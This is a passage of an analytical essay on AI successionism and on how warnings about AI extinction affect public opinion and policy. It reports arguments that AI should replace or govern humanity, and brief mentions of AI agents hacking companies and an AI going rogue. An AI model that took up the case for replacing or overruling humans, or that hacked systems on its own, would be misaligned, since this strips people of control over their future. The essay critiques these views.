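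Successionists disagree about how good the successors would have to be. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes people like Faggella, who oppose human torment and destruction, from more extreme groups such as Way of the Future, which tried to found a religion that worshipped an AI godhead. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, says on Faggella's interview series, The Trajectory, that humans should step aside if the machines are conscious.

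### A symposium in New York

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the event first-hand. The organisers admitted its reporter on condition that the article name only the keynote speakers. Faggella compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and the audience applauded loudly when he asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it much further.

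Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he wanted humans to merge with AI and then take it "off the leash", though only a select group of people would make it through the transformation. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they learn from human text.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed. He told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

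### Does moral value depend on species?

Successionists usually begin with the principle that pain is bad whoever feels it, and that a being's species is no better a reason to ignore its pain than a person's race. Many of their opponents accept this. If AI systems can feel, their lives matter too. If they can feel more than humans, or there are far more of them, a utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing might conclude that a world of AI would be better than a world of people.

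The sums can justify enormous gambles. Suppose a future run by humans contains 1 unit of wellbeing, and a future full of AI contains 1,000 units if the AI systems are conscious and none if they are not. If *q* is the chance that they are conscious, replacement has the higher expected value whenever

1,000*q* > 1,

so a 0.1% chance would be enough. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for such a future. But the figure of 1,000 is a guess that nobody can check, and the calculation assumes that people have to decide now. Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years. Waiting a thousand years to find out whether machines can feel would use up a millionth of that time. A successionist could reply that humanity might destroy itself while it waits, but that would be an argument for making humanity safer first.

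The view that replacement would not be a disaster depends heavily on AI being conscious, which is easy to forget. Leithauser noticed that Moravec first put "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for signals in a robot's software, but then dropped the quotation marks and wrote as if robots had feelings. The essay *Should The Future Be Human?* says that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI has nothing resembling them. It also asks whether AI systems would be separate individuals or more like a hive mind, and whether they would care about art or do science out of curiosity. A civilisation without consciousness, individuality, art or curiosity could be extremely capable and still contain nothing that a successionist values.

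Even if the successors were conscious, the principle would only show that their interests count alongside ours. Most people would be horrified by a proposal to replace the population of one country with happier people from another, although both groups are human. Someone who believes AI systems have equal moral status can likewise object to their replacing humanity.

### Evolution and inheritance

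Another common argument is that evolution has always replaced its products, so it was bound to replace humanity too. At the symposium, Faggella said it would be silly to tie all moral hopes for ever to 23 chromosomes. Sutton's 2026 talk *The future of AI* presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

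None of this makes replacement good. Evolution also produced malaria, which people try to eradicate. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit adds in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that every genocidal ideology has claimed to understand where history is heading.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson says that AI systems are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to. Genes are one way to pass on such resemblances, but for hundreds of thousands of years humans have changed mainly through culture, which AI is now inheriting. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit many of our features, need our help, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

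By that standard, AI systems that displaced people's children would do badly, because they would harm our other descendants. The theory also explains why creatures tend to favour their descendants, but does not show that they ought to. A reader replied to Hanson that people rarely care about descendants as such, and care instead about particular people they know and about humanity in general.

### Consent and attachment

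Kulveit's simplest objection is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so those who want a different outcome would have to use force or trickery. He accepts that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to machines, but thinks people today are far from wise enough. He also argues that the living have no right to make such a decision for everyone who might come after them. Unlike the objection about force and trickery, this argument assumes that people who may never exist have claims on us, which some of the philosophers discussed earlier deny.

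Other critics defend loyalty to humanity without claiming that humans are better than machines. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls himself an "unapologetic human chauvinist" in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on a Harvard lecture. He bases humanity's claim on having built the civilisation that AI would take over, not on intelligence. A citizen doesn't lose the right to run their own life because a neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* similarly argues that keeping humanity human is a reasonable goal that the average person would share.

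Attachment to humanity seems a good enough reason to reject replacement. A successionist might answer that racists also appeal to loyalty, but parents can put their own children first without harming anyone else's. People can likewise refuse to give up humanity's place and still treat conscious machines decently.

### How many insiders hold the view

Nobody knows how common successionism is among AI researchers and executives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked whether future AI would be a tool without goals of its own and whether people could always turn it off. Researchers who would welcome replacement could have answered these questions the same way as researchers who would dread it.

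Vox writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" because people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and influential think tanks attended the symposium. But people could attend without agreeing, as Carson showed, and some of those present only wanted to enhance humans. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a June 2026 interview, the journalist Jasmine Sun found that people building AI had several motives, including belief in a worthy successor, optimism about humanity and a conviction that nobody can stop the technology.

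Estimates also tend to mix successionism with two related positions.

| Position | Who is in charge? | Do humans continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Humans who have become partly digital | In an altered form |
| Handover | AI | Yes |
| Successionism | AI | Perhaps not, and that would be acceptable |

Sam Altman is an example of the first. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which he wrote that humans could either fade out after creating digital intelligence or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". In 2026, the research organisation Forethought argued for handover, saying that AI would make much better decisions than people on many important subjects. It favours AI that would revise its values after careful reflection, because it expects that a world locked into something like today's values would miss almost everything worth having.

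Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control to AI, and that support is even higher inside AI companies. This is one observer's impression, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing it. The estimate also doesn't measure support for successionism, since someone who wants a benevolent AI to govern people may be appalled by the idea of letting them die out.

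In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report and Anthropic's denial. Dario Amodei, the company's head, also rejected the idea. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". Williams doesn't believe him and points to more explicit statements by others at the company, but these would show only what a few leaders think, not what the rest of the staff think.

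### Did insiders keep quiet because they saw no loss?

A few well-known people fit this explanation. Musk testified that Page lacked concern about AI safety. A description of *Mind Children* on the Social Science Research Council's website says Moravec invites readers to imagine a "wonderful postbiological future" rather than warning them of a takeover. Sutton goes further and argues against the warnings. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him telling a conference that fear of AI is "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he wants people to approach AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

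But Moravec and Sutton said openly, in books and lectures, that machines might take humanity's place. If Musk is right, Page's reported remarks led to a warning and to the creation of OpenAI, a rival to Google. The heads of several leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, so indifference to humanity's end can't explain the industry's behaviour as a whole.

Resignation may account for more of the silence. Ball writes that many people in the industry expect humans to lose their dominant position in the world, but usually say so only quietly or not at all. Some of them approve, while others can't imagine how people would stay in charge of machines far more intelligent than themselves. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a man building AI at a large company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", but he could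 see no other option and most feared everyone dying. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know handover isn't a good solution but have no better plan. Someone in this position regrets the loss but sees little point in warning people about it.

### A comforting belief for people who build AI

Kulveit tries to explain why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. He says that most people working to make AI more powerful know the argument that humans could lose control of it. They also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict causes the discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Successionism relieves it. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the people building it are heroes, and the future will be good even if it contains no humans.

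According to Kulveit, successionists build their view that replacement would not be a disaster from ideas that were already popular. Guilt about the environment can make humanity seem to deserve replacement, and opposition to racism makes the charge of speciesism more persuasive. He expects the pressure to adopt the view to be greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI. He also thinks chatbots could help spread it, because users who become convinced that a chatbot is conscious may start campaigning for its rights.

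Commenters on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that people can explain away any belief they dislike in this way. One recalled the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that believers in AI catastrophe enjoy feeling that they know an enormously important secret. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't make the danger any less real. Kulveit replied that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes, and that people with some competence in philosophy see clear mistakes in them. He gave no figures, and a bad argument can still be someone's real reason for believing something.

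The history doesn't fit his account especially well. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, long before most AI researchers had reason to feel guilty about the dangers of their work. Hanson, Rees and Faggella don't build advanced AI for a living. Kulveit says that builders more often reassure themselves in other ways, such as by thinking that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build advanced AI first. His theory might still explain the researcher on the hotel balcony. To test it, someone could survey new employees when they join an AI company and again a few years later. If the belief mainly eases people's consciences, it should become more common among these employees than among similar people who took other jobs. Nobody seems to have run such a survey.

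### Disgust and curiosity

The public may hear little about replacement because the idea strikes most people as disgusting or absurd. Vox's reporter thought the average person would probably find the symposium's views repugnant, though this was not a survey result. Speakers have expected this reaction for years. Paul Horn, a former head of research at IBM, began a talk on machines that would surpass their makers by asking his audience to hold off on their "intellectual gag response" (Alabama Public Radio, 2014). Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

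Journalists have often presented successionists as eccentrics. Leithauser took Moravec's ideas seriously and called his book "thought-provoking on every page", but also mentioned Moravec's fondness for breakfast cereal with bananas and chocolate milk. The *Wall Street Journal*'s phrase "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and Futurism's headline are jokes. Vox described people discussing the end of humanity over cocktails. But it also argued that successionists were gaining political power and that their opponents needed a better account of what humans should become.

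These examples show how some reporters wrote about the view, but not how many others ignored it, or why. Disgust could just as easily have increased coverage, since a scientist who welcomes human extinction makes a good story. If few people hold the view, editors would also have had little reason to return to it. The taboo probably had a more direct effect on what insiders would say on the record, as the symposium's rules suggest.

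By the autumn of 2026, the press was treating the transfer of power to AI as a political question. By early December, Altman, Amodei, Alexandr Wang of Meta and the governor of Maryland had all publicly defended human authority over the future. In an October analysis for the *New York Times*, which the site Taralej published in Bulgarian, Ezra Klein asked readers to imagine a button that would make China permanently superior to the United States in technology and wealth. Americans would get new medicines, cheap energy and a life of leisure in return, but could never take back control. Klein then replaced China with AI. He wrote that people had focused on the danger of catastrophe, and he wanted them to consider what they would lose if AI developed as its investors hope.

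## Whether warnings change minds

Klein invented the button to make readers care about something they had overlooked. How well such appeals should work depends on why people neglect the danger. A vivid warning ought to help if people underrate the danger because no example comes to mind, but it may not change their priorities if they already believe in the danger and rank other problems higher.

A warning can change a person's beliefs, such as how likely they think extinction is. It can also change how they rank the danger against other problems, or lead them to act, for example by writing to a legislator, giving money or voting differently. Most studies measure belief, which takes a single survey question.

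### Fear and the sense that something can be done

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. The standard account of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to Witte, people first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both try to control the danger, for instance by giving up smoking. The others try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting whoever brought it up.

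This is discouraging for anyone who warns about AI. Hardly any threat could be more serious than everyone dying, but most people can do very little about it. An international treaty might work, but ordinary people can't negotiate one.

The evidence on fear appeals is more encouraging than the model. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The effect was 0.43 when the message described an effective response and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

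A smaller analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues in 2013 fits Witte's model better. It included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's sense that they could do something about it. The threat changed behaviour only when that sense was strong. Perhaps fear alone can change people's attitudes, but they also need to believe in a response before they act.

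Most of this research is about health, where people can respond to a warning on their own, for example by getting vaccinated. Nobody can prevent an AI takeover alone, so warnings about it could well have less effect on behaviour.

### Leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they advise campaigners to lead with jobs, relationships and mental health rather than extinction. They argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The first reason fits poorly with Tannenbaum's finding that frightening messages don't backfire. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how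 people respond to warnings about AI.

In a test on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk had the lowest average score. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

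This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether any of them work. Some theme will rank first and another last whether all six would move people to act or none would. Respondents were also guessing what would persuade them, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything.

Jobs may also be a weaker theme than the ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Witte's terms, retraining was a response they could carry out, but it put no pressure on a government.

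The advice about relationships and mental health relies mostly on evidence other than the message test. In June 2025 the researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Overall, 60% were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. In the message test, mental health did badly, partly because one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled the average down. Without that message, people picked the mental health messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling, which gives little reason to lead with them.

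### Whether such campaigns win the right policies

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will produce rules that also guard against catastrophe. A government that wants to prevent chatbot suicides might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules could catch a system that was about to escape its developer's control. They admit that a campaign could instead stall at symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots.

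Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks softened messages have already failed. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls supporters of a defeated AI safety bill telling him that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson from politicians' objections to regulation. Senator Ted Cruz had said that it would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance that it would entrench the largest companies. Soares concluded that politicians saw the bill as ordinary regulation of a young industry and had not understood that it was about extinction. However, Cruz and Vance might have said the same after hearing the bluntest warning, since competition with China is a convenient objection to almost any limit on AI.

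Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) offers better support for Soares's worry. The polling firm combined survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos made between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos that presented AI as a tool of the rich against ordinary workers raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The firm's sample script says AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It promises displaced workers a new job, income protection of up to $250,000, health care and secure housing, all paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI.

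ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a response from a technology policy think tank, objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis. Even if the forecast were sound, the plan would not slow AI development or keep powerful systems under human control. It would also do little about slow displacement, because workers would have no leverage in guaranteed jobs that nobody needs done.

Other surveys suggest that campaigners can win support for relevant policies without first convincing people that extinction is likely. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. Among voters, 70% supported major fines for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% supported them for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Campaigners who start with the first case should find it easy to add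 the second.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) similarly reports that people in the firm's focus groups that July supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. It recommends promoting measures including compulsory reporting of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis, both of which address loss of control.

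Soares could reply that such support is fragile. A legislator who backs safety testing only to protect children has no reason to object to an amendment limiting the tests to children's products. This seems to me the strongest reason for a campaign to mention extinction at some point, even if it opens with another issue.

The dispute largely disappears for slow displacement, which starts with lost jobs. The difficulty there is getting people to think beyond wages, about who will hold power once firms no longer need workers. Neither approach does much about replacement that people consent to, which no safety test or off switch would prevent.

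### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

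The survey's respondents estimated twice how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which overstates the change because 61% of respondents chose the same band both times. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

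The newcomers moved most.

| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had never heard the arguments would plausibly have more to learn from them, but the 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people. Respondents also reported their familiarity with the arguments only after the event, when those who had just heard a surprising argument might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand.

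Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The survey did not ask whether anyone planned to do anything about it. People could also agree without ranking the danger above any other issue. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, but AI still ranked far down their lists of issues.

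The audience members were also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Sceptics might have reacted quite differently.

The study also had no control group of people who answered both surveys but heard a different talk, so researchers can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of sitting among worried people for an hour or wanting to please the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the published figures exaggerate the change. And since everyone answered the second survey at the event, we can't tell whether the new estimates lasted after it ended.

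### Experiments on messages

Randomised experiments provide the missing control group. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction slightly changed people's beliefs about what AI could do.

Longer texts don't necessarily change the beliefs one would expect them to. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms matters, and found that it made little difference. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

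Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The evidence favoured a change by about 37 to 1 for views on safety testing and by over 147,000 to 1 for views on AI's effect on society. It was inconclusive for beliefs about losing control of AI, and it favoured no change by 7 to 1 for beliefs about AI replacing human workers. After reading about catastrophe, people had a lower opinion of AI but did not clearly become more likely to believe that humans might lose control of it.

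Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, but they measured the Doomsday packet's effect by comparing its readers' answers before and after, as at Harvard. The questions about control and testing also differed between the two surveys, so some of the change could come from the wording. There was no later follow-up.

The most informative recent experiments concern risks other than AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy failure affects them personally. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the treatment group wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. One control group read a story by an expert on the same subject, and another used the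 system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| | Writing about something else | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| | Writing about something else | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

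Both experiments made the risk feel closer by nearly the same amount, but support for the policy rose strongly in only one. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites, a less polarising subject. However, they also changed the policy questions between the experiments, which could explain part of the difference. In the science experiment, support rose only among people who knew little about the subject. This matches the Harvard pattern, this time with proper control groups.

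These results show that a few minutes of writing can make a remote risk feel personal, though they don't resolve the doubts about the theory that people think about distant events more abstractly. The method would probably work better for slow displacement than for extinction. People could easily write about living on an allowance in a town where AI makes all the decisions, but a story about everyone dying has little daily life to describe.

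### Who gives the warning

Engagious came closest to comparing messengers, using dial tests in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they listen. In July 2026, conservative and liberal focus groups heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants, most of whom had never heard of the incident, were horrified.

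If so, an example worked better than an authority, as one would expect if people judge danger by what comes to mind. But the firm gives no figures or sample size, did not assign people to the two versions at random, and changed other parts of the script too. For instance, the August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive.

*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which uses a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that people think worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believe AI science is causing unintended consequences. People who believe this may not trust AI scientists as a group, but they could still readily accept a warning from one of them, since it confirms what they already suspect.

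People respond to agreement among scientists. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus raised support for beneficial uses of AI. Someone warning of extinction can't honestly claim a similar consensus, because experts disagree about how likely extinction is.

Toscano and Stone found that 60% of voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", while only 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. But the researchers hid the speakers' names, so the result doesn't show whether hearing from a religious leader changes people's minds. The pope's statement is also hard to disagree with, and it doesn't mention extinction.

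Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read the same warning attributed to a scientist, an executive, a priest or someone who had just resigned from an AI company. It would be cheap to run, and the events of September 2026 make the effect of a resignation especially interesting.

### From belief to priority and action

Warnings changed people's beliefs in several of these studies, at least for an hour or so. The evidence that they change priorities is much weaker. Coleman and colleagues found that reasoned arguments had little effect on how people ranked extinction against other issues. In the satellite experiment, people rated both the importance of the problem and spending on it about half a standard deviation higher. But they used sliders from 0 to 100, which is easier than ranking the problem above other issues such as health care.

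Changing people's beliefs might do little by itself to make AI a political priority. In The Argument's poll of June 2026, only about one in 13 of the voters who thought extinction from AI was likely put AI among their top two issues. As a rough estimate, if newly persuaded voters behaved the same way, convincing another 10% of the electorate would raise the share who prioritize AI by less than one percentage point. People who have just heard a powerful warning might care more than the average believer, but the effect might also wear off.

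None of the studies of AI warnings described here measured whether people wrote letters, donated or voted. Research on climate change suggests that strong feelings may not be enough to change behaviour. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested emotional letters, written by AI as if from the future, on American parents. The letters increased empathic concern but did not make climate change feel more certain or more personally relevant, and the study found "clear limits" to how much such messages can change behaviour.

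Toscano and Stone came closer to measuring political action. They described to each respondent one candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting laws that make AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. They advise taking such statements "with a grain of salt", since people often misjudge how they will vote. They did not test a candidate who promised to prevent extinction.

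## How the risk reaches the political agenda

Officials sometimes take up a danger that few voters rank highly and ignore one that frightens most of them. Political scientists have tried for decades to explain why, mostly by studying problems such as pollution, road accidents and hurricanes, which had already hurt people. Extinction and replacement have no past victims, so the same explanations may not apply. The best test so far came in September 2026, when extinction from AI suddenly became front-page news in the United States.

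### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs tried to explain why Americans keep losing interest in problems they haven't solved. His essay "Up and Down with Ecology" describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

1. The problem exists and may be serious, but only experts and interest groups follow it.
2. Some dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel sure that society can solve the problem if it tries.
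3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest falls as people get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from brief revivals, but agencies and programmes that date from the alarm often survive.

Downs expected this pattern when most people don't suffer from a problem day to day and many people gain from its causes. AI fits both conditions, since hardly anyone has suffered because an AI system escaped its developer, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. We would therefore expect alarm about extinction to fade quickly unless new incidents keep reviving it. However, Downs thought concern about pollution would last longer than most because pollution was visible, threatened nearly everyone, and could be blamed on a few rich companies. The last two reasons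 also apply to AI, but people can't see the danger of extinction the way they can see smog.

Concern about terrorism shows how far such a decline can go. According to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026), 46% of Americans polled by Gallup in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, named terrorism as their top concern. In August 2026 fewer than 1% did. Two polls 25 years apart can't show how quickly concern fell or why. People may have got bored or noticed that no attack on the same scale followed.

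The laws passed after the September 11 attacks lasted much longer than public concern about terrorism. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks. The next year it created the Department of Homeland Security, which still exists. A short period of public attention can therefore affect policy for decades if lawmakers pass laws before it ends.

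### Policy windows

John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, interviewed people in Washington who worked on health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials learn of problems through statistics, crises or complaints. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

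Officials act when a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics come together. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window and thought it usually closes soon. Someone with a proposal ready can attach it to the new problem while the window is open, but anyone who starts drafting after a crisis will probably be too late.

A danger with no victims is at a disadvantage in the problem stream. Transport officials can count road deaths every year, but human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to respond to it. People who warn about extinction have to rely on expert estimates, test results and near misses, which are easier to dispute than a death toll. But a policy window can also open without any victims, when an election brings new people to power.

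Slow displacement can show up in statistics such as unemployment and labour's share of national income. Officials who saw those figures worsen would probably treat this as a jobs problem, and might never ask whether people were also losing influence.

The main weakness of Kingdon's account is that it can be made to fit almost any history after the fact. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (Martino et al., 2026) uses it to argue that a policy window may soon open for age ratings on songs. The theory is more useful for identifying what was missing when an issue led to no action than for predicting when action will come.

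### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what happened in American politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. Such an event harms mainly one place or group, or reveals that much greater harm is possible.

Because of that last alternative, the theory can apply to a danger that has never killed anyone. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Investigators found no deaths from radiation, but the accident made a far worse one easy to imagine, and it changed American nuclear regulation. A near miss with AI could likewise make extinction easy to imagine and change how AI is regulated. Birkland also found that events matter most when organised groups are ready to use them as proof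 that the system is unsafe. The industry usually responds that the accident was an isolated failure.

A near miss may still not change what AI companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers and considers the effect of a "warning shot", a limited disaster that falls well short of extinction. The main idea can be shown in a simplified version. Suppose that whoever builds the system first wins a prize worth *V* if it turns out safe, which has probability *q*. The other developer gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. The expected payoffs are

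going first: *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

letting the rival go first: −(1 − *q*)*D*.

If both developers' systems have the same chance *q* of being safe, going first is better by *qV*, where *V* is the value of going first with a safe system. The harm from a disaster, *D*, doesn't affect this advantage, because a developer suffers from the disaster whoever causes it. A warning shot that convinces both sides that *D* is twice as large therefore doesn't weaken their reason to race. It can even strengthen that reason if a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts the chances of being safe at 90% for its own system and 80% for its rival's, the advantage of going first becomes 0.9*V* + 0.1*D*, which grows with *D*.

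The calculation assumes that if one developer holds back, the other will carry on. A law that stopped both would change the payoffs, and according to the paper, a warning shot could still work if it were severe enough to make governments impose liability. The model therefore casts doubt on promises of voluntary restraint after an accident, but not on the idea that an accident can lead to legislation.

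### Warnings that did not break through

The American public had heard many warnings in the year before September 2026. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In October the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In March 2026 *The AI Doc*, a documentary about whether AI would save humanity or destroy it, opened in American cinemas.

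None of them made AI a priority for voters. By June 2026, after all three, only 6% put it among their two most important issues. The three may have had more effect on politicians. Sanders's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, from March 2026, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed protections against the dangers of AI. Its first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. In Kingdon's terms, the earlier campaigns may have added to the policy stream but had little effect on the problem stream.

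The table compares these warnings with the extinction statement of 2023 and with the resignation that started September's coverage.

| Warning | Who gave it | Had AI agents recently hacked companies on their own? | Time until the next federal election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Heads of AI companies, leading scientists | No | 17 months |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Researchers outside the companies | No widely known case | 14 months |
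| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, celebrities | No widely known case | About a year |
| *The AI Doc*, March 2026 | Film-makers | No widely known case | 7 months |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | A researcher at Anthropic | Yes | 8 weeks |

### September 2026

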